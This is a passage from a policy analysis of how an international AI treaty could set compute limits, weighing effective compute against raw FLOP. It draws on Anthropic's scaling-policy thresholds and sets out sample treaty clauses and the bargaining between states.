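The buffer is sixfold when *s* is about 2.8, and 36-fold when *s* is half that. If *s* is twice as large, the buffer is only about 2.4-fold, which is less than the testing interval, so a model could pass from safe to dangerous between two tests. The evaluators would also have to know that 90% was the right figure for danger. Checking the buffer directly would mean training a model with six times the compute to see whether it was dangerous, which the buffer was meant to prevent.

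Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024. In the review, which is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but expected it might need quantitative predictions later.

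According to the same review, some of the tests did not let the model reason step by step or submit the best of several answers. Leaving out such techniques lowers the score, so the model appears further from dangerous capabilities than it is. This error could have used up the buffer even if the buffer had been the right size. Anthropic judged a serious underestimate unlikely. But Davidson and colleagues found that making a very large number of attempts at a coding problem could improve performance as much as a more than 100-fold increase in training compute, far more than a sixfold buffer could cover.

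The new version of the policy, published with the review, no longer had a buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explains in its changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict with confidence how large the buffer should be, though the company hoped to do so eventually. Instead, Anthropic would argue case by case that a model was far enough below each danger threshold. It would also informally forecast how much test results might rise before the next round of testing because of further training and better techniques.

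### Comparing a new model with the last one

Versions 2.0 to 2.2 kept the fourfold interval. Under their definition, a new model had a *K*-fold increase in effective compute if it improved on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with *K* times the training compute. The comparison was meant to show whether the new model was notably more capable than the last model to go through full testing, so the baseline moved forward with each round of tests.

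A moving baseline keeps every comparison short, which avoids the enormous extrapolations of the LSTM example, but even a short comparison can be quite far off. With the highest and lowest estimates of *k* in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the same gain in capability counts as a fourfold or a tenfold increase in effective compute. Errors also accumulate. If a company records five fourfold steps and each was really fivefold, the true total increase is about 3,100-fold instead of 1,000-fold. The company can ignore this error because it only wants to know when to test again. A treaty would need an accurate total because its limit would stay at a fixed distance from the original reference recipe.

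Anthropic planned to measure performance on a weighted set of datasets in areas such as coding and science that were relevant to the dangers in question. This sensibly addresses the worry that a general index would miss a rise in one dangerous ability. But the policy did not include the weights, and in it Anthropic called the method an open research question and warned that it might replace effective compute with a similar metric.

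Another trigger covered fine-tuning, prompting and the software that turns a model into an agent. Anthropic would run a full round of tests after six months' worth of these improvements, measured in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. The interval had been three months, but the company found that this pushed its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. At Anthropic's own informal estimate of a threefold gain a year from post-training, six months of improvements would be worth about 1.7-fold. Matching the fourfold trigger in that time would take a 16-fold gain a year.

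Counting months is a problem because progress can come in jumps. The roughly tenfold gain that Ho and Berg report from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests would have gone far past the fourfold trigger in one step. If it had come just after a round of testing under the policy, the calendar rule might not have required another round for almost six months. The official in charge of the policy could order a test sooner, so the rules left the most important recent case to that official's judgement.

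One rule in version 2.2 was close to a real cap. If Anthropic had a model that needed stronger security and could not provide it immediately, it would not train an equally or more capable model until that security was in place. Staff would compare each new model with the existing one during pretraining, and pause training if the new model reached "1x or more in Effective Compute".

At 1x, evaluators only need to check whether the new model performs at least as well as the old one, so a dispute over *k* makes no difference. A treaty could define its limit the same way, by naming a model that no new one may match. But the comparison is of little use unless it happens during training, and a partly trained model is hard to judge. Anthropic pointed out in the first version that such a model has not yet had all its fine-tuning, and that its abilities may not grow in proportion to compute partway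 through a run.

### The thousandfold threshold

Version 2.2 also used effective compute to describe how fast AI was advancing. Its highest threshold for AI research was the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic would consider this threshold reached if the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

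To put a number on this, the company multiplied three yearly rates. Training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, and better algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold. Anthropic took both figures from Epoch AI. Its informal estimate for post-training added another threefold. The product is

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

and two such years give 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

The post-training gain is the least certain of the three factors, and an error in it has a large effect because squaring the total also squares the error. The table shows the results if that gain was twofold or sixfold instead. The last two columns leave out growth in raw compute, which a treaty cap would stop, and show how quickly the remaining gains would use up a margin of two orders of magnitude in raw FLOP.

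| Yearly gain from post-training | Effective compute growth in one year | Growth in two years | Yearly gain under a fixed cap | Margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 24-fold | 550-fold | 5.6-fold | 2.7 years |
| 3-fold (Anthropic) | 35-fold | 1,200-fold | 8.4-fold | 2.2 years |
| 6-fold | 71-fold | 5,000-fold | 17-fold | 1.6 years |

The threshold could therefore be anywhere from 550-fold to 5,000-fold because of one informal estimate. The other factors are uncertain too. Ho's estimate of tenfold a year for all algorithmic progress, including post-training, gives a threshold of about 1,800-fold, but the low and high ends of Ho's range give 71-fold and 44,000-fold. Multiplying separate gains may also overstate the total, as it did in Patel and Han's experiments.

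"Two years of progress in one" is a definition more robust to measurement error than "a thousandfold". If evaluators measure the new year and the old ones with the same method, and it exaggerates every year's gains, both sides of the comparison will be too high and some of the error will cancel. With a fixed figure of 1,000, this no longer happens once the method changes. There was also a practical difficulty, because the world's most capable model might belong to a competitor, and Anthropic would not know the model's recipe or raw compute.

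### From a number to a judgement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, kept the threshold but removed its number. The company would now treat the threshold as crossed once it determined that a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. A report on the risks of all its released models, due every three to six months, replaced the old testing schedule.

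Readers soon noticed that the new wording was ambiguous. A model that doubled researchers' productivity might seem to meet it, but doubling the work that goes into research need not double the speed of progress. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defined a doubled rate as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. Effective compute remained in a footnote as an illustration. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup", a doubled rate would mean about 81-fold.

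The threshold depends heavily on the baseline. Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly growth factor, so ninefold growth becomes 81-fold, while the earlier policy's 35-fold growth becomes more than 1,200-fold. Version 3.1 changed the baseline from the 2018 to 2024 record to the rate Anthropic would expect if AI had made no significant contribution to AI research, a rate nobody can observe. The company also had to find it plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounted for much of the doubling.

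Under version 3.1, the company could count as having doubled its rate of progress without any visible acceleration. Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold without help from AI, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. Since 9 is 3 squared, progress is twice as fast as it would have been. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ruled this out by adding a condition to the threshold. Progress also had to be twice as fast as the fastest rate the company had seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In the example, effective compute would have to grow 81-fold a year. According to the changelog, the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

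Without a compute figure, Anthropic had to use other evidence, including a survey of its own staff for the February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) objected that the survey summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and recommended a bigger sample and more detailed answer options. Anthropic now has a capability index for comparing models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one unreleased model scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, with wide error bars. Nobody can convert that difference into effective compute without a reference curve.

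In its August report, Anthropic said it was just below the threshold, though it was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted report. With the ninefold baseline from the policy's footnote, a factor of 1.97 corresponds to a 76-fold increase in effective compute over the year, and a factor of 2 to an 81-fold increase. No method for estimating effective compute could reliably distinguish these two increases.

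On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model itself did not meet the threshold. The next day, the company announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company act on a doubling that it either observes or expects.

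One good reason to allow a forecast is that benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. Anthropic admits in the filing that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until it had already happened. But forecasts are hard for outsiders to check, and the filing does not identify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or the date. A treaty body that waited for measurements would detect an acceleration late, but if it relied on developers' forecasts, it would have trouble verifying them.

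### What carries over to a treaty

Anthropic could not work out how far its models were from danger, even with full access to them. This suggests that negotiators would struggle to calculate how wide a treaty margin should be. But the difficulty was predicting when dangerous abilities would appear, and a margin in raw FLOP requires the same prediction. Negotiators who think danger begins at 10^27 FLOP when it really begins at 10^26 would make the same mistake in either unit.

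Keeping a chosen margin from shrinking is an easier problem. Evaluators have to compare a new recipe with an old one, and they can do this on models that are not dangerous. The fourfold interval was such a comparison, and it stayed in Anthropic's policy longer than the buffer did. Anthropic dropped the interval in version 3.0. Its main stated reason for rewriting the policy was that a company acting alone cannot keep the world safe if its competitors carry on, which has nothing to do with the unit.

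Still, the interval is only weak evidence that such comparisons work well. Anthropic's policy included neither the reference curve nor the weights of its datasets, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation. Errors also mattered less than they would under a treaty. If the company overestimated an increase in effective compute, it ran its tests a little early, and if it underestimated one, the six-month rule would eventually require the tests anyway. A treaty inspector who made the same errors would forbid a legal training run or allow an illegal one.

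Anthropic could also change its rules much more easily than a group of states could. It revised its definition of a doubled rate twice within five months of version 3.0, and each time it needed only its board's approval, after consulting the trust that oversees the company. Rival governments would have to negotiate every such change, and some would gain from a looser definition.

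## Writing the margin into a clause

The main ways to write a margin into a treaty differ in who must estimate the efficiency multiplier and when. Suppose the states believe that danger begins at 10^27 FLOP with the reference recipe and want a margin of two orders of magnitude. The limit is then 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. A developer whose recipe has a multiplier of 30 may use 10^25/30, or 3.3 × 10^23 raw FLOP. If another team of evaluators estimates the multiplier at 200, the same developer may use only 5 × 10^22 raw FLOP.

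The two estimates differ by 0.8 orders of magnitude. If the states accept 30 and the correct value is 200, a run of the permitted size has an effective compute of 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and only 1.2 of the margin's two orders of magnitude remain. Such a dispute is quite likely, because the highest and lowest values of *k* in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* give a gap about this large for a recipe two years ahead of the reference.

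| Way of drafting | What the text limits | When the states must choose between 30 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cap sized in effective compute | 3.3 × 10^23 or 5 × 10^22 raw FLOP for everyone | Once, before signing |
| Raw cap that falls | The same, lowered at intervals | Before signing, and again at any revision based on measurement |
| Cap on each run's effective compute | 10^25 effective FLOP | Before every large run |
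| Table of discounts | 10^25 FLOP divided by the factors for listed techniques | When they set or change the factors |
| Raw cap with a freeze on algorithms | 3.3 × 10^23 or 5 × 10^22 raw FLOP, using approved techniques only | Once, before signing |

### A raw cap sized in effective compute

The simplest clause uses effective compute only to choose the number:

> No Party shall conduct or permit a training run of more than 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The Parties chose this limit so that a run at the limit, using the most efficient recipe known at signature, has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP under Annex A.

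Inspectors would only have to count operations, and a developer could work out before training whether a run was legal. The clause's second sentence would bind nobody, but it would give a later review conference a standard for changing the number.

The clause needs a rule for counting operations, because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. Scher and colleagues would convert the operations to their equivalent in a common 16-bit format, or count the operations actually performed, whichever total is higher. A developer who switched to 8-bit arithmetic could not then count each operation as half a 16-bit operation.

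MIRI chose its cap of 10^24 FLOP by similar reasoning, but without a formula. It judges that today's best models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but may be close, so it sets the limit below the compute used to train them. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The limit also allows for the progress MIRI expects before an agreement takes effect. MIRI calls the cap a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the algorithms and data of that time, will be too little to train a superintelligence.

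In the stipulated example, that delay could remove most or all of the margin. With a multiplier of 30, a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25, which leaves a margin of 1.5 orders of magnitude. After two more years at a threefold yearly gain, 0.6 orders would remain. At a tenfold gain, a run at the cap would be past the danger level when the treaty took effect. The drafters should therefore set the cap for the recipes they expect on that date instead of those known at signature.

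A single number also applies equally to developers whose recipes differ in efficiency. A developer with a multiplier of 3 would reach only a tenth of the permitted effective compute, while one with a secret recipe that has a multiplier of 200 would use up 0.8 orders of magnitude of the margin without breaking any rule. The larger problem is that recipes keep improving after the treaty takes effect. To preserve the full margin for two years at a tenfold yearly gain, the states would have to start with a cap of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, far stricter than necessary in the first year.

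### A raw cap that falls

A schedule can spread the reduction over time:

> The limit is 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP in the first year. On each anniversary it falls to one-tenth of its previous value, unless the Parties unanimously decide otherwise.

If *m* is the original margin in orders of magnitude, *g* the true yearly gain in efficiency and *s* the scheduled yearly cut, the margin after *t* years is

*m* − *t* × log10(*g*/*s*).

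The next table gives the margin after two years, just after the second cut. The gains run from the slow, older estimate to the top of Ho's range.

| Yearly cut in the cap | True gain 3-fold | True gain 10-fold | True gain 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 | none, and past the danger level |
| 3-fold | 2.0 | 1.0 | none, and past the danger level |
| 10-fold | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

A tenfold cut gives decent protection across the whole range, but it makes the cap harder to enforce. After two years the cap would be 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could do that much training in under three days at the speed MIRI assumes. The states would have to monitor much smaller clusters or accept that they could not enforce the cap.

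A schedule also works poorly when advances are sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. In the example, a similar advance would remove almost 0.9 orders of magnitude from the margin between one anniversary and the next.

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) proposed a limit on training compute that rises by 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or 58%, a year. The limit starts at 10^24 FLOP in 2022 and reaches 10^25 in 2027 and 10^27 in 2037. Under this schedule, GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, would have been delayed until March 2029.

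Nardo intended this as a common target, like the 2°C target for global warming, and left open how governments would enforce it. The suggested measure is an "effective training footprint", which is close to effective compute. If a major innovation cuts the compute needed for a given score by a factor of *r*, the footprint of any model that uses the innovation is multiplied by *r*. The footprint also includes the compute of any earlier model the developer built on. Because the adjustment covers only major innovations, it would not count small improvements, which could add up to a large gain over several years.

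Nardo gave no single justification for the target, so that people with different reasons could support it, but suggested that society takes five to ten years to adapt to a shock on the scale of ChatGPT. A rising limit would slow AI down, but it would not preserve a margin. Nardo's limit would reach the example's danger level in 2037.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Any such limit needs a starting point and a unit, and the choice of unit could decide which models it stops. A cap on the growth of raw compute would miss a developer who trained a much better model with the same number of operations. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. If better training recipes raised effective compute tenfold each year,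 they alone would add 1.5 orders of magnitude by then.

One reply to Nardo's proposal was to limit the yearly rise in the average score on a basket of benchmarks, much as economists track inflation with a basket of goods. Another was to keep limiting compute but use the basket to adjust the limit. The second idea suits a treaty better because inspectors can still enforce a raw number:

> Every six months, the Technical Body shall measure the efficiency multiplier of the most efficient recipe known to it, using the benchmarks in Annex B. The new limit is 10^25 FLOP divided by that multiplier.

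This clause would account for a sudden advance, though up to six months late. At a steady tenfold gain a year, the margin would shrink by half an order of magnitude between revisions, so the drafters should add that much to it at the start. The clause also works only for recipes the Technical Body knows about. And a basket gives developers a reason to move into subjects it does not cover, so the body would have to add new subjects as they appear.

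Heim and Koessler want regulators to review thresholds at least every couple of months, and more often if progress speeds up. But they think a threshold should fall no faster than efficiency improves, because society may learn to defend itself against a given capability, or researchers may find that it was never very dangerous. That is a good argument when the danger is cyberattacks, since defenders can use the same models to repair their software. It is much weaker if the states fear a system that nobody could control.

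The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to update its threshold when necessary for developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The formula for a margin in effective compute should leave out hardware efficiency, because better hardware makes a given run affordable to more developers but does not make the resulting model more capable.

Another automatic rule that Heim and Koessler discuss ties the threshold to the largest training run so far, for example by setting it one order of magnitude lower. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025. With a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest run, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year. This would make the workload more predictable for a regulator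 who has to inspect the models.

For a ban, though, such a rule would not adjust for algorithmic progress. Once the treaty forbade larger runs, the largest run so far would stay the same, and so would the cap on raw compute, while developers could keep improving their training methods. If someone broke the treaty with a larger run, the rule would raise the limit for everyone else, unless the drafters excluded illegal runs.

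The default when states disagree also matters. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto on the Council. If either country benefited from the old limit, it could restore that limit by withholding consent. In the sample schedule above, the cap falls unless everyone agrees to stop it, so no single state can block the cut. That seems the better default for a safety margin, although it would be harder to get states to sign.

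### A cap on each run's effective compute

The most direct clause applies the limit to each model separately:

> No Party shall conduct or permit a training run whose effective compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Before any run of more than 10^22 raw FLOP, the Technical Body shall forecast the run's efficiency multiplier from pilot runs. The run shall use no more than 10^25 FLOP divided by the upper end of that forecast.

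A cap set in effective compute would treat developers more fairly than a single raw-compute cap for everyone, because developers with less efficient training methods could use more operations. The safety margin would also stay the same size without revision, at least as long as the evaluators' forecasts were accurate.

Nobody can measure a run's effective compute until training is over, but the developer needs permission before then, so the permission must be based on a forecast from smaller runs.

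Scale dependence can make that forecast badly wrong. Suppose evaluators measure a multiplier of 30 in a pilot run of 10^21 FLOP and permit a full run of 3.3 × 10^23. In the power-law formula for the reference recipe and the new one, the multiplier grows with compute whenever the ratio of the exponents, *b*/*a*, is above 1. If *M*₀ is the multiplier in a pilot run of *C*₀ FLOP, a full run of *C* FLOP has the effective compute

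*M*₀ × *C* × (*C*/*C*₀)^(*b*/*a* − 1).

| *b*/*a* | Effective compute of the full run | Margin left, in orders of magnitude | Raw compute that would have met the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^25 FLOP | 2.0 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 1.1 | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 | 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 1.39 | 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 | 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP |

The last row uses the ratio for a Transformer measured against an LSTM, so it is an extreme case for a treaty with a modern reference. But an inspector who did everything correctly at the pilot stage could still lose half the margin.

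Pilot runs of several sizes would reduce the error. Evaluators could require runs at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the planned compute, and check whether the multiplier was rising. Together these runs would add about 11% to the compute used. Evaluators would then have to extrapolate over only one order of magnitude. Even with a ratio of 1.39, ignoring the trend over that last step would cause an error of about 2.5-fold. Evaluators could still miss an ability that appeared only in the full run.

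Using the upper end of the forecast means that uncertainty reduces the developer's permit. If the evaluators' range is 30 to 200, the developer gets 5 × 10^22 FLOP instead of the 3.3 × 10^23 that the lower end would allow. Developers therefore have a reason to provide good data, because a narrower range usually means a larger permit. But they also have a reason to make the pilot models look weak, because a lower multiplier increases the permit.

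The clause must also cover a model that turns out to exceed the effective limit even though its developer followed the permit exactly. Punishing the developer for the evaluators' error would be unfair, but allowing the model's release would defeat the purpose of the cap. The drafters could treat only exceeding the permitted raw FLOP as a violation, but still require the developer to lock up any model over the effective limit. Locking up the model is a poor substitute for preventing the run, because the dangerous model would already exist.

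Heim and Koessler rated the two units on several criteria that matter for regulation. They describe the ratings as a first pass.

| Criterion | Raw training compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Medium |
| Measurable before development | Yes | No |
| Externally verifiable | High | Medium |
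| Updates required | Medium | Low to medium |

Effective compute's only advantages over raw compute are that it correlates better with risk and needs fewer updates. Heim and Koessler add that it tracks risk only as well as the performance measure behind it. If that measure is prediction loss, they think effective compute is no better than raw compute but looks more meaningful, which might lead regulators to skip other tests. They still hope that a standard basket of benchmarks could one day make it the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. In 2024 they thought it was best suited to use inside companies, and Anthropic tried it that way.

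They also worry that publishing effective compute alongside raw compute would reveal how far a company's algorithms had advanced. Under this clause, the permit alone would reveal that, because anyone who learned that a developer was allowed to use 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP under a limit of 10^25 could divide the limit by that figure to find the multiplier. The states could keep permits secret, but then a rival could not check whether the Technical Body had been too generous.

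Despite these problems, an effective-compute limit could be useful as a second check. A cap on raw compute would determine which training runs developers may start, and tests of the finished models would show whether the cap was still low enough. If a model trained within the cap scored above the effective-compute limit, the states would know to lower the cap for the next run.

### Discounts for listed techniques

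The states could avoid forecasting each run by publishing a factor for every important technique:

> The limit on a training run is 10^25 FLOP divided by the combined factor in Annex C for the techniques it uses. A run that uses any technique not listed in Annex C has a combined factor of 200.

A developer could look up the limit before training, and the same techniques would give the same limit in every country. For example, Gundlach and colleagues collected rough estimates of 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, 1.68-fold for better tokenizers and at most 3-fold for better datasets. If those gains multiplied, a run that used all three would have a factor of about 10 and could use about 10^24 raw FLOP.

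However, gains do not simply multiply. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, gains that would multiply to 21.7-fold when measured separately came to only 7.9-fold when measured together. An annex based on the separate results would set a limit of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 1.3 × 10^24, and the developer would lose almost two-thirds of the compute that the treaty was meant to allow.

The annex could correct for this overlap. Gundlach and colleagues raise each gain to the same power so that the product matches the combined measurement. In their data the power is 0.67, which reduces the product from 21.7 to about 7.9. A technique worth 2-fold alone would then count as 1.6-fold. But the exponent comes from one set of changes in very small models, and another set might overlap more or less. Testing every combination of just ten techniques would take 1,024 experiments. Evaluators could instead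 test each developer's complete recipe, which would make the annex unnecessary.

The error from multiplying is at least on the safe side, but omitting a technique is not safe, so the sample clause gives unlisted techniques a high default factor. Without the default, a secret technique would have a factor of 1, and a developer would benefit from inventing one and not disclosing it. The default would cause many arguments about what counts as a technique, because almost every training run includes some small unlisted change, and a developer could describe a real advance as a minor variant of a listed method.

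Data improvements would be especially hard to list, because data filters improve by degrees and no sharp line separates one technique from the next. Patel and Han found that better data gave a larger gain than better model recipes, so the hardest part to list may be the most important. Some factors would also need different values for different amounts of compute, because the gains depend on scale.

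### A raw cap with a freeze on algorithms

If recipes stopped improving, raw and effective compute would stay in a fixed ratio, and one conversion at the start would be enough:

> No Party shall conduct or permit a training run of more than 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A run of more than 10^22 FLOP shall use only the techniques in Annex D.

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a technical body keeps a whitelist of approved methods, and any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only those. Inspectors check the code against the list before training begins. The list covers data curation and data generation as well as architectures and optimisers, so it would cover the gains that an annex of discounts would probably miss. The body can also authorise exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

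The authors dislike restricting research but think it is unavoidable. At the rate they cite, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring falls by two-thirds each year, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They also fear sudden advances, and new approaches to AI that need far less compute than deep learning.

The whitelist does not apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP. MIRI accepts a second risk here, that illicit research could make 10^22 FLOP enough for a superintelligence. In the example, a run of 10^22 FLOP would need a multiplier of 100,000 to reach the danger level of 10^27. If the best recipe at signing has a multiplier of 30, secret researchers would have to improve on it more than 3,000-fold, which would take about three and a half years at a tenfold yearly gain. They would presumably be slower than a whole industry working in the open, although a single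 breakthrough could shorten the time.

Even under a perfect freeze, developers could legally make gains by tuning approved techniques better or combining them in new ways. A fourfold gain, which Hernandez and Brown sometimes got from a smoother learning-rate schedule alone, would use up 0.6 orders of magnitude of the margin. The definition behind the whitelist also leaves out methods that do not change the model's parameters, such as better prompting, which could make a model more capable without new training.

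MIRI would close the list when the agreement came into effect, allowing any algorithm that existed before then. This would give developers a strong reason to invent and register as many techniques as they could while governments were still ratifying the treaty. Nardo foresaw a similar problem with the starting level of a growth limit. If the level depended on the day of the negotiations, anyone who wanted a looser limit would gain by delaying them, so Nardo tied it to 1 January 2022, more than a year before writing. A whitelist could likewise close on a date before the talks began, though this would exclude some techniques already in wide use.

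Of the five clauses, this one relies least on accurate measurement, because the states convert between the units only once. But it is otherwise the most demanding, because they have to restrict research and agree on what counts as new. If they are unwilling to do this, a raw cap that falls by default is probably the most practical choice.

### Would a cap slow the drift?

All of these calculations treat the yearly gain in efficiency as independent of the cap. But the cap may reduce that gain, since researchers need compute to test new ideas. If it slowed algorithmic progress a good deal, the states could lower the cap more gradually.

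In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible under a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2 (2019), and about half with no more than eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

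A treaty cap would probably interfere even less than this suggests, because it applies to each training run, while Barnett's hypothetical limit applies to all the operations a researcher uses in a given period. A laboratory with enough chips could run any number of experiments below the cap. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, so a single run at the cap of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP would use about 8,000 times as much compute.

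The count understates the compute used, because published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later work showing that an idea still worked in large models. But researchers with little compute would use it more carefully, so they might need less than the count suggests. The study covers neither post-training nor the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The compute used to develop new ideas was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation that needed a significant amount of compute would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks caps at about that level might slow progress.

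Gundlach and colleagues suggest a stronger effect, concluding that limits on compute, including regulation, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. If the most valuable techniques give larger gains in larger runs, a limit on compute reduces what developers get from them. It might also keep researchers from discovering some of them, because a technique can look useless or even harmful in a small model.

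The two findings can be reconciled. Barnett estimates how much compute it took to develop a technique, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much the technique is worth at different scales. The Transformer took little compute to develop and became very valuable in large runs, but much of its value was available well below the proposed caps. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from switching to it at 352-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1% of the strictest proposed cap, 10^24 FLOP. A cap at that level would have stopped the gain from growing further, but developers would have kept most of the gain they had by 2023.

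The effect should become stronger as a cap falls. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of progress may have increased effective compute only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. But 10^16 FLOP is far below any cap in the example, so the states could not count on so small an increase.

Barnett's "half" also doesn't measure how much each innovation was worth. If a cap blocked techniques that supply half of each year's gain on a logarithmic scale, a tenfold yearly gain would become about 3.2-fold, and a margin of two orders of magnitude in raw FLOP would last four years instead of two. If the cap blocked only the less valuable half of the innovations, the margin would hardly last any longer.

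The drafters should therefore base the first cuts on the rate of progress without a cap. If progress turned out to be slower, the cap would have been too strict for a year, and they could postpone the next cut. If they instead assumed a slowdown that didn't happen, developers might legally train models inside the margin before anyone noticed, and lowering the cap afterwards would not remove those models.

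## Agreeing on the conversion between states

Every clause in the previous section needs at least one conversion between effective compute and raw FLOP. Rival governments would have to agree on a reference recipe, a set of tests and a multiplier, and each choice would help some developers and hold back others.

### Who gains when the unit changes

Suppose state A has 14 times as many AI chips as state B, but B has a better training recipe, with an efficiency multiplier of 50 compared with A's 10. The states want to keep every model at or below an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP, two orders of magnitude below the danger level of 10^27 FLOP. A single cap on raw compute has to be low enough for B's recipe, so it is 10^25/50, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

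| Type of cap | A's largest run, in raw FLOP | A's effective compute | B's largest run, in raw FLOP | B's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^23 | 10^25 |
| Effective | 10^24 | 10^25 | 2 × 10^23 | 10^25 |

Changing the unit lets A use five times as many operations. B can use the same number as before, but it loses its fivefold lead in effective compute.

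The ratio of 14 comes from two real sites. In the Epoch AI study *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment and then worked out which chips Huawei could have installed. Their estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

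Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Huawei's Horinger campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Comparing two sites is not enough to establish the compute ratio between two countries, but the gap in chip production also looks likely to last. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory that AI chips need, its output in 2028 would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

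Under a low cap, though, even Horinger has far more chips than one training run needs. At the speed MIRI assumes, it could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed cap, in about three and a half hours, and Colossus 2 could finish it in 15 minutes. The difference would matter more for a run at the loosest proposed cap, 10^27 FLOP, which would take Horinger 144 days and Colossus 2 about 10 days.

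A's extra chips would still be useful under a low cap, because A could run more experiments and more copies of its finished models. If the best legal models in both states were equally capable and needed the same compute to run, A could run 14 times as many copies as B. B's better recipe partly makes up for this under a raw cap. B would lose that compensation under an effective cap, and might reasonably ask for something in return.

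The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) created a fund, financed mainly by industrialised countries, to cover developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying. An AI treaty could similarly offer B access to chips for permitted uses, which Scher and colleagues suggest as an incentive for countries to join.

It is less clear that China is B. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would match American ones that year, while the United States kept far more chips. That could mean China has better recipes, but Chinese developers could also have used as much compute on each model despite having fewer chips in total, or distilled other developers' models. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that a Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. If American companies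 have better recipes as well as more chips, a cap on effective compute would take away their lead in recipes, and Washington would have a reason to prefer a cap on raw FLOP.

### Bargaining over the reference and the tests

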